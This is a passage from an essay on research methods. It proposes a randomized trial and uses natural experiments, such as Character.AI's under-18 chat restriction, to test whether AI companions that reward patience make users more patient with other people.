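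| Effect (d) | Per arm, by the formula | After using earlier scores | To recruit, with 30% dropout | All three arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 290 | 420 | 1,260 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,180 | 1,680 | 5,050 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 4,710 | 6,730 | 20,190 |

Recruiting more people can offset the smaller sample caused by dropout, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when some kinds of people are more likely to leave. If impatient users of the contingent companion tire of its flat replies and quit, those who stay will look patient regardless of what the companion taught them. Paying participants in all three arms the same amount to answer surveys, including those who have stopped using the companion, should limit this bias.

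A trial of about 5,000 people is ambitious but possible, given that Kirk's team recruited 3,534 for their two studies. Calling everyone three times at each of four points would take about 60,000 calls. At five minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or roughly three years' work for one caller. The researchers might not need to make every call. *Power to Detect What?* discusses sequential analysis, in which researchers look at the data at planned points and stop early if the answer is clear. They have to use a stricter test at each look, because every look is another chance of a false positive.

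Brouk's *$3.5M grant to aid Purdue Psychological Sciences researcher's examination of AI conversational agents* describes a similar project that is already funded. The psychologist Louis Tay and two colleagues in Toronto have three years to design chatbots that act as reflective coaches and to track their effects. The funder, the John Templeton Foundation, says the project will use experiments and longitudinal studies with behavioural assessments to test whether the chatbots can build character virtues. This would test virtue better than a satisfaction questionnaire. But a coach both teaches and encourages, as PEACH did, so without a yoked arm the project could show that its chatbots work without showing that reward was the reason.

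### Agreeing on the rules before the results

The researchers should submit the trial as a registered report, so that a journal accepts or rejects it on its design. Reviewers see the hypotheses, scoring rules and planned analysis before any data exist, so they can still improve the design, for instance by objecting that the callers' scripts are too easy to recognise. After the trial, reviewers check only whether the researchers followed the plan and whether their conclusions fit the data.

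A null result also calls for an equivalence test, because "not significant" can mean that an effect is absent or that the study was too small to detect it. In an equivalence test, researchers assume that the effect is large enough to matter unless the data show that it is both above −0.1 and below 0.1. The data show this if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. With about 25 people per group, the *Grand Theft Auto* trial by Kühn and colleagues could not have passed such a test, even if its measured effects had been exactly zero.

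For an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero, each arm needs 17.1 / d² people, slightly more than before. That raises recruitment from 1,680 to about 1,850 per arm. The standard error at three months would then be about 0.034, with these possible outcomes:

- **An estimate of 0.02.** The 90% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08, so any effect is too small to matter.
- **An estimate of 0.12.** The 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.19, so rewarding patience had an effect.
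- **An estimate of 0.055.** The trial can neither rule out zero nor rule out 0.1. This happens only between about 0.044 and 0.067.

If half of the participants are still answering at twelve months, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.11 at that point.

People who disagree about the answer should run the trial together, in what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. Defenders of the habit view would make sure that the reward was strong enough to work, and sceptics would look for ways in which participants might guess the hypothesis. Such projects don't always end in agreement. In 2001 Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published one on errors in judging probabilities, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and they still disagreed about what some of the results meant. The collaborators should therefore sign a table like this one before the first participant joins:

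| Result | View it favours |
|---|---|
| Contingent users become more patient than yoked users in the app, and are still more patient with callers three and twelve months after access stops | Rewarded conduct becomes character |
| Contingent users become more patient in the app, but any effect on callers is too small to matter | Conduct stays where it was rewarded |
| Contingent users are more patient with callers in week eleven but not three months after access stops | Neither fully: conduct carries over but does not last |
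| Contingent and yoked users treat callers alike, and both are less patient than people without a companion | Companions change what users expect of people |
| Contingent users are more patient with callers than yoked users, who are less patient than people without a companion | Both the habit view and the expectation view |
| Contingent users become no more patient in the app than yoked users | None, because the reward did not work |

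The fifth result is the best argument for the yoked arm. Suppose that having a warm companion makes people less patient by 0.15 and that rewarding patience makes them more patient by 0.15. The two effects would cancel, and contingent users would treat callers exactly as people without a companion do. A trial with only those two arms would find no effect, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that companions don't change how people treat each other.

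The fourth result may not be due to higher expectations, because lost practice with people could also make users less patient. To test this, the researchers could ask participants after each call how well the caller had understood them. If expectations have risen, companion users should give the same callers lower ratings.

### Closures as natural experiments

Companies sometimes withdraw AI companions from millions of people at once, at no cost to researchers. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

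The age limit lets researchers compare users of nearly the same age. A user who turned 18 in early November kept his chats, while one born four months later lost them until March. People four months apart in age are otherwise much alike, so if the two groups differed in how they treated others in late February, the closure would be a likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The groups can't be much closer in age, because someone who turned 18 in December got his chats back within weeks.

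In practice the age cutoff was not sharp. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that users can easily enter a fake age, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the enforcement as weak. The keenest users had the most reason to lie, so those who actually left were probably less attached. Others could move to a different app. The company also phased in the change, first limiting use to two hours a day and then lowering the limit over the following weeks, and it offered teenagers stories and videos with the same characters. The lawsuits were in the news throughout, and some parents must have started watching their children's phones more closely.

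The closure also took a source of comfort away from some users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes users for whom age restrictions removed an established way of coping. A teenager who snaps at his mother in December may be doing so because he misses his companion, regardless of what it taught him.

Even a perfectly enforced closure could not show on its own that the companion had changed users durably. If the teenagers who lost access treated people the same way in February as those who kept it, the companion might have permanently changed both groups or never changed either. Only measurements from before they started using it, or a similar group who never had, could show which explanation was right. A closure is better at showing that an effect goes away. If teenagers who lost access began to see more of their friends, as Zhao's participants did, that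 would suggest the companion had been taking up their time.

Do and colleagues have made the widest use of such events so far. They listed 30 closures and restrictions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. For 19 of the 30 events, they used the language on the relevant Reddit forums in the previous 90 days to project what people would have written without the change, then compared this with what people actually wrote. They compared whole forums over only the 14 days after each event, so the results can't show whether any individual changed for longer than that. The study also measures distress rather than how people treat each other.

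None of the 30 events isolates reward, either. The only one that removed a single feature was Replika's withdrawal of erotic role-play. A much better natural experiment would be for an app to drop its affection score but keep the character, and to do so in some countries months before others. Companies often introduce changes in stages. If one of them told researchers the dates in advance, the researchers could have the same rambling callers ring users in both sets of countries before and after the change.
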